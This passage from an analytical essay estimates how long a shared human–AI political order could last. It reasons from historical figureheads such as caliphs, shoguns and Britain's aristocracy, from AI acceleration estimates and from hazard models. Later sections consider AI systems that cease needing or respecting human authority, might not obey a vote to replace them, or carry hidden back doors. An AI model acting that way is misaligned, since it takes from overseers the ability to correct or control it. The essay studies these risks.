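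Losing power made the caliph's position safer. Rivals had killed or blinded four of the five caliphs before al-Muti', but he reigned for 28 years. The Seljuk Turks, who replaced the Buyids in 1055, also kept the caliph in place. As the Seljuks weakened in the twelfth century, the caliphs regained control of much of Iraq and ruled there until the Mongols destroyed the Baghdad caliphate in 1258.

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II in 1764. The next year he gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company stopped paying within a decade. In 1803 it captured Delhi and put him on a pension. It continued to mint coins in his name until 1835, almost thirty years after his death. In 1857 rebel soldiers proclaimed his grandson, Bahadur Shah, their leader.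 The British recaptured Delhi, put Bahadur Shah on trial and exiled him to Burma.

### Why the strong left them in place

The Buyids could take Baghdad by force, but they wanted its people to obey without constant fighting. They were Shia Muslims and most of their subjects were Sunni. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Buyids*, ordinary people believed they could not properly fulfil their religious duties unless the caliph had appointed their judges and preachers. The caliph therefore gave Buyid rule a legitimacy that the Buyids could not provide themselves. Similarly, acting as the emperor's tax collector made the East India Company's rule in Bengal look lawful to other Indian rulers.

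Japan's shoguns also tried to create their own legitimacy. Cipperly (2016), in *Tōshō Daigongen Shū*, describes how the Tokugawa promoted the worship of their founder, Ieyasu, as a god. But his divine title still came from the imperial court.

How long the weaker side kept its place depended partly on whether the stronger side could take over its legitimacy. In China, rulers claimed a mandate from heaven that could pass to a new family. The warlord Cao Cao took control of the last Han emperor in 196, and his son took the throne 24 years later, in 220. Replacing the dynasty was harder to justify in Japan. Ng's *Redefining Legitimacy* explains that Tokugawa-era historians modified the Chinese idea of a mandate and developed theories of their own, including one based on the imperial regalia. The Japan Times' *Japanese emperors between the people and the gods* (2005) adds that Japanese emperors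 were never supreme commanders in the Roman sense. A shogun could therefore hold all military power without seeming to take the emperor's place.

The Frankish mayors kept their Merovingian kings until the Church gave them another source of legitimacy. In the seventh century, enemies of the mayor Grimoald killed him after he put his own son on the throne. Before taking the throne himself, a later mayor, Pepin, asked Pope Zachary whether a man without power should be called king. The pope wanted Frankish help against the Lombards, who threatened Rome, and answered that the man with the power should have the title.

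Rivalry among the powerful also protected figureheads. Three Buyid brothers divided their conquests, and their heirs fought one another for titles that only the caliph could grant. In 977 one of them, Azod al-Dawla, marched on Baghdad and took his cousin's title. A Buyid who abolished the caliphate would have lost access to these titles, and a rival might have set up a caliph elsewhere. *The Buyids, the ‘Abbasids and the Shi‘ah* reports that the first Buyid ruler of Baghdad planned to give power to a Shia family, until his vizier dissuaded him. One of the supposed candidates had been dead for nine years by then, which is part of why other historians think chroniclers invented the story later.

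The East India Company deferred less to the Mughal emperor as it defeated its rivals. It broke the power of the Marathas in 1818 and conquered the Sikh state in 1849. In 1843 its officials stopped giving the emperor ceremonial gifts that acknowledged his higher rank, and in 1856 they decided that the title would end when Bahadur Shah died. The 1857 revolt only brought that end forward. By the same logic, humans might keep their formal position longer under many competing AI systems that had a use for a neutral authority than under one dominant system.

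Most of these figureheads were also cheap. The Mughal emperor's pension was about 1.2 million rupees a year, less than 1% of the Company's revenue in India. Japan's samurai, the hereditary warrior class, cost far more. With their families they made up about 6% of the population, and after the shogunate fell in 1868 their stipends took roughly a third of the new government's revenue. In 1873 the government began conscripting commoners, so it no longer needed the samurai as soldiers. In 1876 it replaced all the stipends with bonds, which paid most samurai much less, and a samurai rebellion the next year failed. Japan's emperor, who cost little and still gave the government authority, kept his throne.

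Humanity would be more like the samurai than the emperor, because it has billions of members to support. But if AI made the economy large enough, supporting them might take only a small share of output.

Fear of setting a precedent seems to have protected these groups' property better than their power. From 1903, Britain broke up the great Irish estates by lending tenants most of the money to buy their farms and paying landlords a bonus for selling, rather than confiscating the land. This fits Assadi's argument that owners have reason to respect one another's property, but the landlords still lost their dominance in the countryside. Even promises of income can fail once the recipients have nothing left to withhold. India's princes gave up their states in the late 1940s in return for pensions that the new constitution guaranteed. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution and stopped the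 payments.

### Britain's landed aristocracy

Millidge expects human owners to decline as the landed aristocracy did. The aristocracy dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution, but Millidge says it became minor or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years.

In Millidge's account, landowners at first owned most of the capital and controlled politics. While the economy depended on farming, they also knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus. But they knew little about what a factory could earn, and they competed with one another for tenants, so industrialists could rent land at an ordinary market price, keep the profits and reinvest them. Millidge adds that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, despite having far less power.

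Historians' figures for Britain broadly support this timing. Thomas Piketty's estimates in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) imply that farmland fell from more than half of Britain's wealth around 1700 to less than a tenth by 1910. Landowners declined more slowly. In *Men of Property* (1981), W. D. Rubinstein found that they made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, over a century after industrialisation began. W. L. Guttsman's *The British Political Elite* (1963) shows that aristocrats still filled about half of cabinet posts into the early 1900s.

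The causes fit Millidge's argument less well. Until the 1870s, farm rents rose while farmland's share of national wealth fell, as we would expect from dilution. But some of the richest landowners did invest in the new economy. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines, and others profited from ports, railways and city land. Cheap grain from North America then reduced English farm rents by roughly a quarter between the 1870s and the 1890s.

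Political reforms also weakened the landowners. The secret ballot, introduced in 1872, stopped them from checking how their tenants voted, and most male farm workers gained the vote in 1884. Governments then taxed large inheritances more heavily. Without these changes, the aristocracy might have kept its influence for longer. It has kept more of its land than its power. Guy Shrubsole estimates in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England.

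A similar decline might take much less than a century or two in a faster-growing economy. British output grew roughly seven- or eightfold between 1760 and 1880, or about three doublings. If the decline depends on growth rather than elapsed time, it would take about thirty years in an economy growing by 7% a year. The political changes might not speed up in the same way, since they depended on campaigns and elections as well as growth.

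The House of Lords, where hereditary peers sat, could veto laws until 1911. In 1893 it blocked self-government for Ireland by 419 votes to 41, although the elected House of Commons had approved it. The peers got away with this because many English voters opposed the plan too. In 1909 they rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The government fought two elections over the dispute and got the king to promise to create hundreds of new peers if necessary. The Lords then voted by 131 to 114 to give up their veto.

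After Britain's House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, it could still delay them for two years, which parliament cut to one year in 1949. In 1999 parliament removed all but 92 of about 750 hereditary peers from the House, and in 2024 the government introduced a bill to remove the rest. The Lords had kept their veto while they avoided using it on the issues that mattered most to the elected majority. Humans who kept a formal veto over AI systems might face the same choice between leaving it unused and losing it.

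### Mitochondria and horses

Some biological partnerships between unequal parties have lasted much longer. Mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni points out that most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. They have survived because the host still needs what they do. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do its mitochondrion's essential work and then lost the mitochondrion entirely.

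Something similar happened to horses when tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, so their number halved about every 14 years. Mohseni argues that a weaker partner lasts either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction, as with domestic animals. In the second case, the stronger partner sets the conditions under which the weaker one survives.

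The number of American horses has since recovered to more than six million, largely because people enjoy keeping and riding them. Affection can therefore preserve a population no longer needed for work, but it has not given horses any say in how they live. The comparison may be too pessimistic about humans, who start with property, laws and weapons to bargain with, as horses did not when the tractor arrived.

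### Keeping the form without the power

A mixed order requires humans to hold real power, so the long survival of a title does not show that such an order could last as long. One way to tell whether an office has real power is to see what happens when it is empty or its holder refuses to cooperate. After King Theuderic IV died in 737, the Franks had no king for six years, and the mayors kept governing. In 972 the Buyid ruler of Baghdad demanded 400,000 silver coins from al-Muti' for a war. The caliph replied that he had nothing left except the mention of his name in Friday sermons, then sold his valuables and paid.

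In 1858, the shogun's government asked Japan's Emperor Kōmei to approve a trade treaty with the United States. He refused, and officials signed it anyway. Opponents of the shogunate rallied around the throne and overthrew the government ten years later. The throne had been largely ceremonial for centuries, but it became powerful again because armed groups wanted to use it.

Such a recovery depends on allies. Go-Daigo relied on discontented warriors, and Kōmei's son, Emperor Meiji, owed his position to lords and samurai who then did most of the governing. Humans who had kept only formal authority would likewise need the support of some powerful AI systems, which might then keep most of the power they won.

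The lifetimes in the table are probably longer than usual, because historians write more about figureheads who lasted. Suppose each of a hundred powerless dynasties had a 5% chance of losing its place each year. They would last 20 years on average, but if historians remembered only the ones that lasted at least sixty, the record would contain about five dynasties with an average lifetime of 80 years. Shorter cases are easy to find. A general put the boy Romulus Augustulus on the western Roman throne in 475, and another removed him the next year.

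The length of each period also depends on when the group lost power, which is hard to date. The Merovingians were figureheads for 64 years if that period began in 687, or 112 years if it began with King Dagobert's death in 639. The caliphs handed their government to a military commander in 936, nine years before the Buyids arrived.

In every political case, the stronger side was also human. Shoguns and emirs still needed millions of people to farm, fight and pay taxes, and they kept figureheads because those people respected them. The newly powerful also wanted to join the old elite. Encyclopaedia Iranica reports that Azod al-Dawla married his daughter to the caliph, hoping to unite their two offices. The plan failed when the caliph refused to consummate the marriage. British industrialists bought country estates and accepted peerages. AI systems might respect human authority if people had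 trained them to, or if the systems relied on human law to settle their own disputes. But if they neither cared about human approval nor needed people's obedience, they would have little use for the legitimacy that kept emperors and caliphs in place.

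## Whether advanced AI shortens or lengthens the lifetime

In the time of the shoguns, caliphs and landed peers, people did the inventing, fighting and governing, so power could shift only as fast as people could act. Advanced AI could either shorten or lengthen the life of a political order. It could speed up the events that bring orders down, so that a mixed order lasted a few decades instead of as long as a typical empire. It could also keep rules and loyalties intact for much longer than people can, which might let an order last for thousands of years.

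### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would start soon after AI can do almost all the thinking that research involves, unless developers have agreed to slow down. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that such an explosion in AI capability starts within ten years.

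Research effort now grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model to work out how much faster it would have to grow:

g = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. Doubling S raises g by only 68%, because researchers duplicate one another's work. As A rises, g falls, because people find the easy ideas first. Making technology grow ten times as fast therefore requires about 21.5 times the research effort immediately, and effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that rate. After ten years, effort would be about 620 times its original level.

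In the more conservative of MacAskill and Moorhouse's two scenarios, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. That leaves a large margin for delays from laboratory work and experiments, which thinking cannot replace, though the margin shrinks if many experiments must be run in sequence. In a footnote, they try a harsher formula, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. The ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, and they accept that their case is no longer clear.

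If the risks to a political order depend on how many events occur, not how many years pass, a tenfold speed-up in events would cut the 220-year average lifespan of the empires Arbesman studied to 22 years. If the old pace returned after ten years, the average would fall only to 148 years, but the chance of surviving those ten years would drop from 96% to 63%.

### Which risks would speed up

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) expects wars and major shifts in power to come faster, because faster thinking would accelerate the technological and social changes that cause them. It could speed up weapons development, cyberattacks, the replacement of human workers, and the loss of human bargaining power in Mohseni's model.

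Other sources of change would stay closer to their present pace. People would still grow old and hand over to successors, and elections would still be years apart. New power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build. If half of the yearly risk to an empire rose in proportion to the speed of technological change and the other half stayed constant, a tenfold speed-up in technology would cut the mean lifetime from 220 years to 40. If only a tenth of the risk rose with technology, the mean would fall to 116 years.

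But the time people need to respond to danger would not shrink either. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare an accelerated decade to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the pace, the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within a day.

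In the earlier example, three independent safeguards each failed in 10% of years, and the order lasted 1,000 years on average. If failures came ten times as often and repairs took a tenth of the time, the mean lifetime would be 100 years. If failures came ten times as often but repairs still took until the next year, each safeguard would fail in 65% of years, and the order would last less than four years on average.

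Slow robot production could protect the human position, because AI needs human physical labor until robots can replace it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that factories were making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year in early 2025. Reaching a billion a year would take about 17 doublings, or 42 years if output doubles every two and a half years, the rate in their example of factories that build more factories. It would take eight years if output doubles every six months, which is about how long they think a robot would take to pay for itself.

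### The pace of AI research in late 2026

The AI company Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind these estimates, so the trend is more informative than the exact share.

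If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 35% faster. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work or make people much faster at the rest.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees to estimate how fast the company's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that, since October 2025, the models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80%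 of the current acceleration to AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than most real work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier acceleration, in April 2024, when the best scores on a similar index began to rise almost twice as fast. Together, the two estimates suggest that AI is improving roughly three times as fast as in 2022 to 2024. That is well short of ten times as fast, and it is weak evidence of how fast medicine, weapons or politics are changing.

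Companies and governments could also decide to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set limits on how capable their models may become and not cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. In the safeguards example, this would mean delaying new shocks until people could make repairs quickly enough.

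Such limits are useful only if companies notice when they reach them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How AI could preserve an order

Faster change would also give people a reason to want more stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if wars and power shifts sped up along with AI, people would see a lot of turmoil in a single year. Anyone who wanted to stay safe and keep their influence for a normal lifetime might then have to make society much more stable than it is now.

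"AGI and Lock-In" argues that AGI would make lock-in possible, meaning that some feature of society becomes so entrenched that it is very likely to persist for a very long time. The paper claims that AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It focuses on what people could build and says little about whether anyone will.

The first step is to store the institution's values. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its authors would have thought about new problems. An AI that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the authors could answer on their behalf. Computers can also store such an AI almost without error by keeping several copies and using the majority version of each digit. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of corruption between checks. The majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks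 with three copies, once in 100,000 with five and once in 80 million with nine. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world.

The institution also needs AI systems whose real goal is to carry out those values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and an institution without serious rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check them.

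Even well-aligned systems' values might drift as they learn. To prevent this, the institution could restart an original copy for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. It could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could also reset systems that do routine work, or have less experienced copies supervise them. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

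Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. If it keeps copies of everything it needs around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending or permanently crippling civilisation this century. If they were the only threat and that rate held, the institution's mean lifetime would be about a million years.

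An institution run by AI would also avoid some of the usual causes of political change, such as succession crises and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. The evidence on how much succession matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Removing succession might therefore do more to preserve a regime's values than to keep it in power.

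Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and survival solid but are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology.

### Preservation without a dominant power

The argument about enemies rests on the assumption that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs, so it can watch everyone closely enough to stop any serious threat. A mixed order may never meet this condition, because it divides power between humans and AI. If either side could crush the other at will, the weaker side would keep its power only as long as the stronger side allowed it.

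One way around this is a dominant institution whose rules preserve human power. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could be stable against everything except chosen sources of change, such as a democratic vote. A good test of whether humans still held real power would be whether the AI systems enforcing the rules would obey a vote to replace those systems. Human power would then depend on the systems' alignment instead of human leverage over them, much as it does with the AI that accepts correction in Mohseni's model.

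*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) describes two routes that need no dominant power. In the first, countries sign a treaty, build all their military and police AI systems to obey it, and inspect each other's systems to make sure. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise, which would solve the commitment problem. Assadi's worry about a hidden back door applies to both ideas. Inspection is also harder if one party is human, because the tests that Finnveden and colleagues propose generally rely on testers at least as competent as the system they test. Humans would have to trust other AI systems to inspect the ones they feared.

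The second route is a world in which defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, so each party can keep what it has. Castles and trenches gave defenders the advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks very advanced technology could give defenders a permanent advantage, perhaps once people and AI systems have settled other star systems. This would help humans only if they still had something worth defending by then.

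The same tools could preserve whatever replaced a mixed order. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. A group that expects someone to soon lock in an order has a strong reason to lock in its own first, so the prospect of lock-in could make it more likely.

### Hanson's objections

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) responds to an earlier book by MacAskill, but its objections also apply to the later arguments. Hanson points out that living forever does not guarantee stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and software, which doesn't die either, "consistently rots".

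Software stops working largely because the programs and machines around it change while it stays the same. Restarting an original copy of an AI would similarly preserve its values, but the copy would understand less and less of a changing world. The methods that Finnveden and colleagues propose therefore work best for an institution that can slow the changes around it, which a mixed human–AI order could not do while going through a century of change in a decade.

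Hanson also argues that immortality does not bring control. Bacteria, which biologists long considered immortal, still compete. He thinks a single power might take over and freeze its values only if one AI leapt ahead very suddenly, which he considers unlikely. A reader of Forethought's summary similarly asked whether several immortal powers with different values would keep fighting and evolving. If so, humans might find allies among the rivals, but no settlement between them would be permanent.

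MacAskill's book favours institutions strong enough to restrain competition while people reflect on their values. Hanson also warns that such institutions might themselves lock values in place. A guardian of a mixed human–AI order would pose the same danger.

### When an order can last forever

Acceleration raises the hazard and preservation lowers it. Their combined effect depends on H, the total hazard accumulated over time, because the chance of survival is e^(−H). The order is certain to end eventually if H grows without limit, but it has some chance of lasting forever if H levels off.

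| Hazard per year | Total over 100 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 13.5% | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| 2% at first, then 0.02/(1 + t/25)² | 0.4 | 67% | 61% |

In the last row, the hazard falls to 0.5% after 25 years and 0.08% after a century, and the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.5. If the hazard fell more slowly, as 0.02/(1 + t/25) without the square, the order would have a 45% chance of lasting a century and a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would be certain to end eventually.

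This distinction matters for what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who can secure their power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. They would not need the technology for permanent control at the start. Suppose each stage has a 5% chance of failure. After ten stages, 10,230 years have passed and the regime has a 60% chance of still being in power. Its half-life is more than 80,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the chance of failure also halves at each stage, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting forever.

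Weaker commitments could grow in the same way. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the country leading in AI could pause development for one month, then extend the pause if it needed more time. Countries could also adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then renegotiate it. But frequent renewal gives an agreement more chances to end. With a 99% chance of renewal each time, a monthly agreement lasts about eight years on average and a yearly one about a century.

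Jacob Watts, a commenter on that essay, objected that a government entrenching itself wants the same thing at every stage, while people who pause to reflect may change their minds. A mixed human–AI order is harder to maintain, because both sides must want to renew it, and the AI may have grown stronger since the last renewal.

Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. A mixed order, however, could end before it becomes permanent. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanent and a 2% chance of ending. It will become permanent in one case out of three, and the average wait until one of the two outcomes occurs is about 33 years. If both chances are ten times as high, the wait falls to about three years, but the order still becomes permanent in one case out of three. Acceleration changes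 these odds only if it changes one chance proportionally more than the other.

The number of disruptive inventions left to make may also be limited. MacAskill argues that once society reaches technological maturity, having discovered nearly everything it can, new technology will stop upsetting the balance of power. If the remaining inventions carry a total hazard of 1, the order has a 37% chance of surviving them, whether they arrive over 300 years or 30. In practice, the chance would be lower over 30 years, since people would have less time to adapt to each invention.

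### Human generations and AI generations

In a mixed order, AI generations would be much shorter than human ones. If a human generation lasts 30 years and developers replace their leading models every six months, one human generation spans 60 generations of AI. An order that lasted twenty years would then span 40 generations of AI, which is a long transient by Hastings's rough standard of dozens of generations, but less than one human generation.

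The relevant kind of generation depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose each new generation of models has a 0.5% chance of overturning the order, perhaps because training gave them slightly different goals. This adds a risk of about 1% a year with two generations a year, and about 6% with twelve. In Chassang's model, an aligned population of twenty AI agents lasts about 1.1 million periods on average, which is 550,000 years if each period lasts six months but only two years if each lasts a minute.

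Someone who helps negotiate a settlement at 40 may still defend it at 70. By then, 60 generations of AI systems would have followed the ones that agreed to it. The settlement would depend on whether each generation passed on its commitments, or on whether people had kept the original systems and still consulted them.

### A worked estimate

To compare these effects, suppose for illustration that ordinary political risks end a mixed order at a rate of 0.4% a year, in line with the record of premodern states. Risks specific to AI add 1% a year while AI depends on people, and 5% a year after that dependence ends in year 30. The total hazard over the first 30 years is 30 × 0.014 = 0.42, so the order has a 66% chance of lasting that long. The hazard then rises to 5.4% a year, and half of such orders would have ended by year 35.

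Each of the other rows changes one assumption. In the last two, people start to entrench the order in year 20 or year 40. The hazard rises until that year, then falls from the level it has reached, along the same curve as in the last row of the previous table.

| Assumptions | Half-life | Chance of lasting 30 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 35 years | 66% | 1.5% |
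| Ordinary risks are as high as for constitutions (3.9% a year) | 14 years | 23% | 0.05% |
| AI stops needing people in year 10 | 20 years | 30% | 0.7% |
| AI stops needing people, but the risk does not rise | 50 years | 66% | 25% |
| Everything happens twice as fast | 18 years | 13% | under 0.01% |
| Everything happens ten times as fast | 3.5 years | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Entrenchment starts in year 20 | None, as 53% never end | 68% | 58% |
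| Entrenchment starts in year 40 | 35 years | 66% | 15% |

Early entrenchment changes the result most, since it gives the order a better than even chance of never ending. It is also the most demanding assumption, because humans and AI would have to solve alignment, agree on rules and find a way to enforce them within twenty years. If entrenchment starts in year 40, only 10% of orders last forever, because AI has stopped needing people by then and the hazard is already high.

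The pace of events has the next largest effect. Buterin's decade would correspond to events happening about three and a half times as fast as in the first row. Millidge's estimate of many decades or even centuries would require slower events or a lower risk once AI no longer depends on people.

The effect of a faster pace depends on whether entrenchment speeds up too. If everything sped up tenfold, including entrenchment, which would then start in year 2 and take effect ten times as quickly, 53% of orders would still last forever. If events happened only twice as fast, but entrenchment still started in year 20 and took effect no faster than before, only 38% of orders would last until year 20, and about 3% would last forever.

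An average lifetime would be misleading because entrenchment matters so much. Suppose entrenchment has a one in five chance of starting in year 20 and otherwise never happens. Half of all mixed orders would then end within about 37 years, but 11% would never end, which makes the mean lifetime infinite. About nine in ten of the orders still standing after a century would be entrenched.
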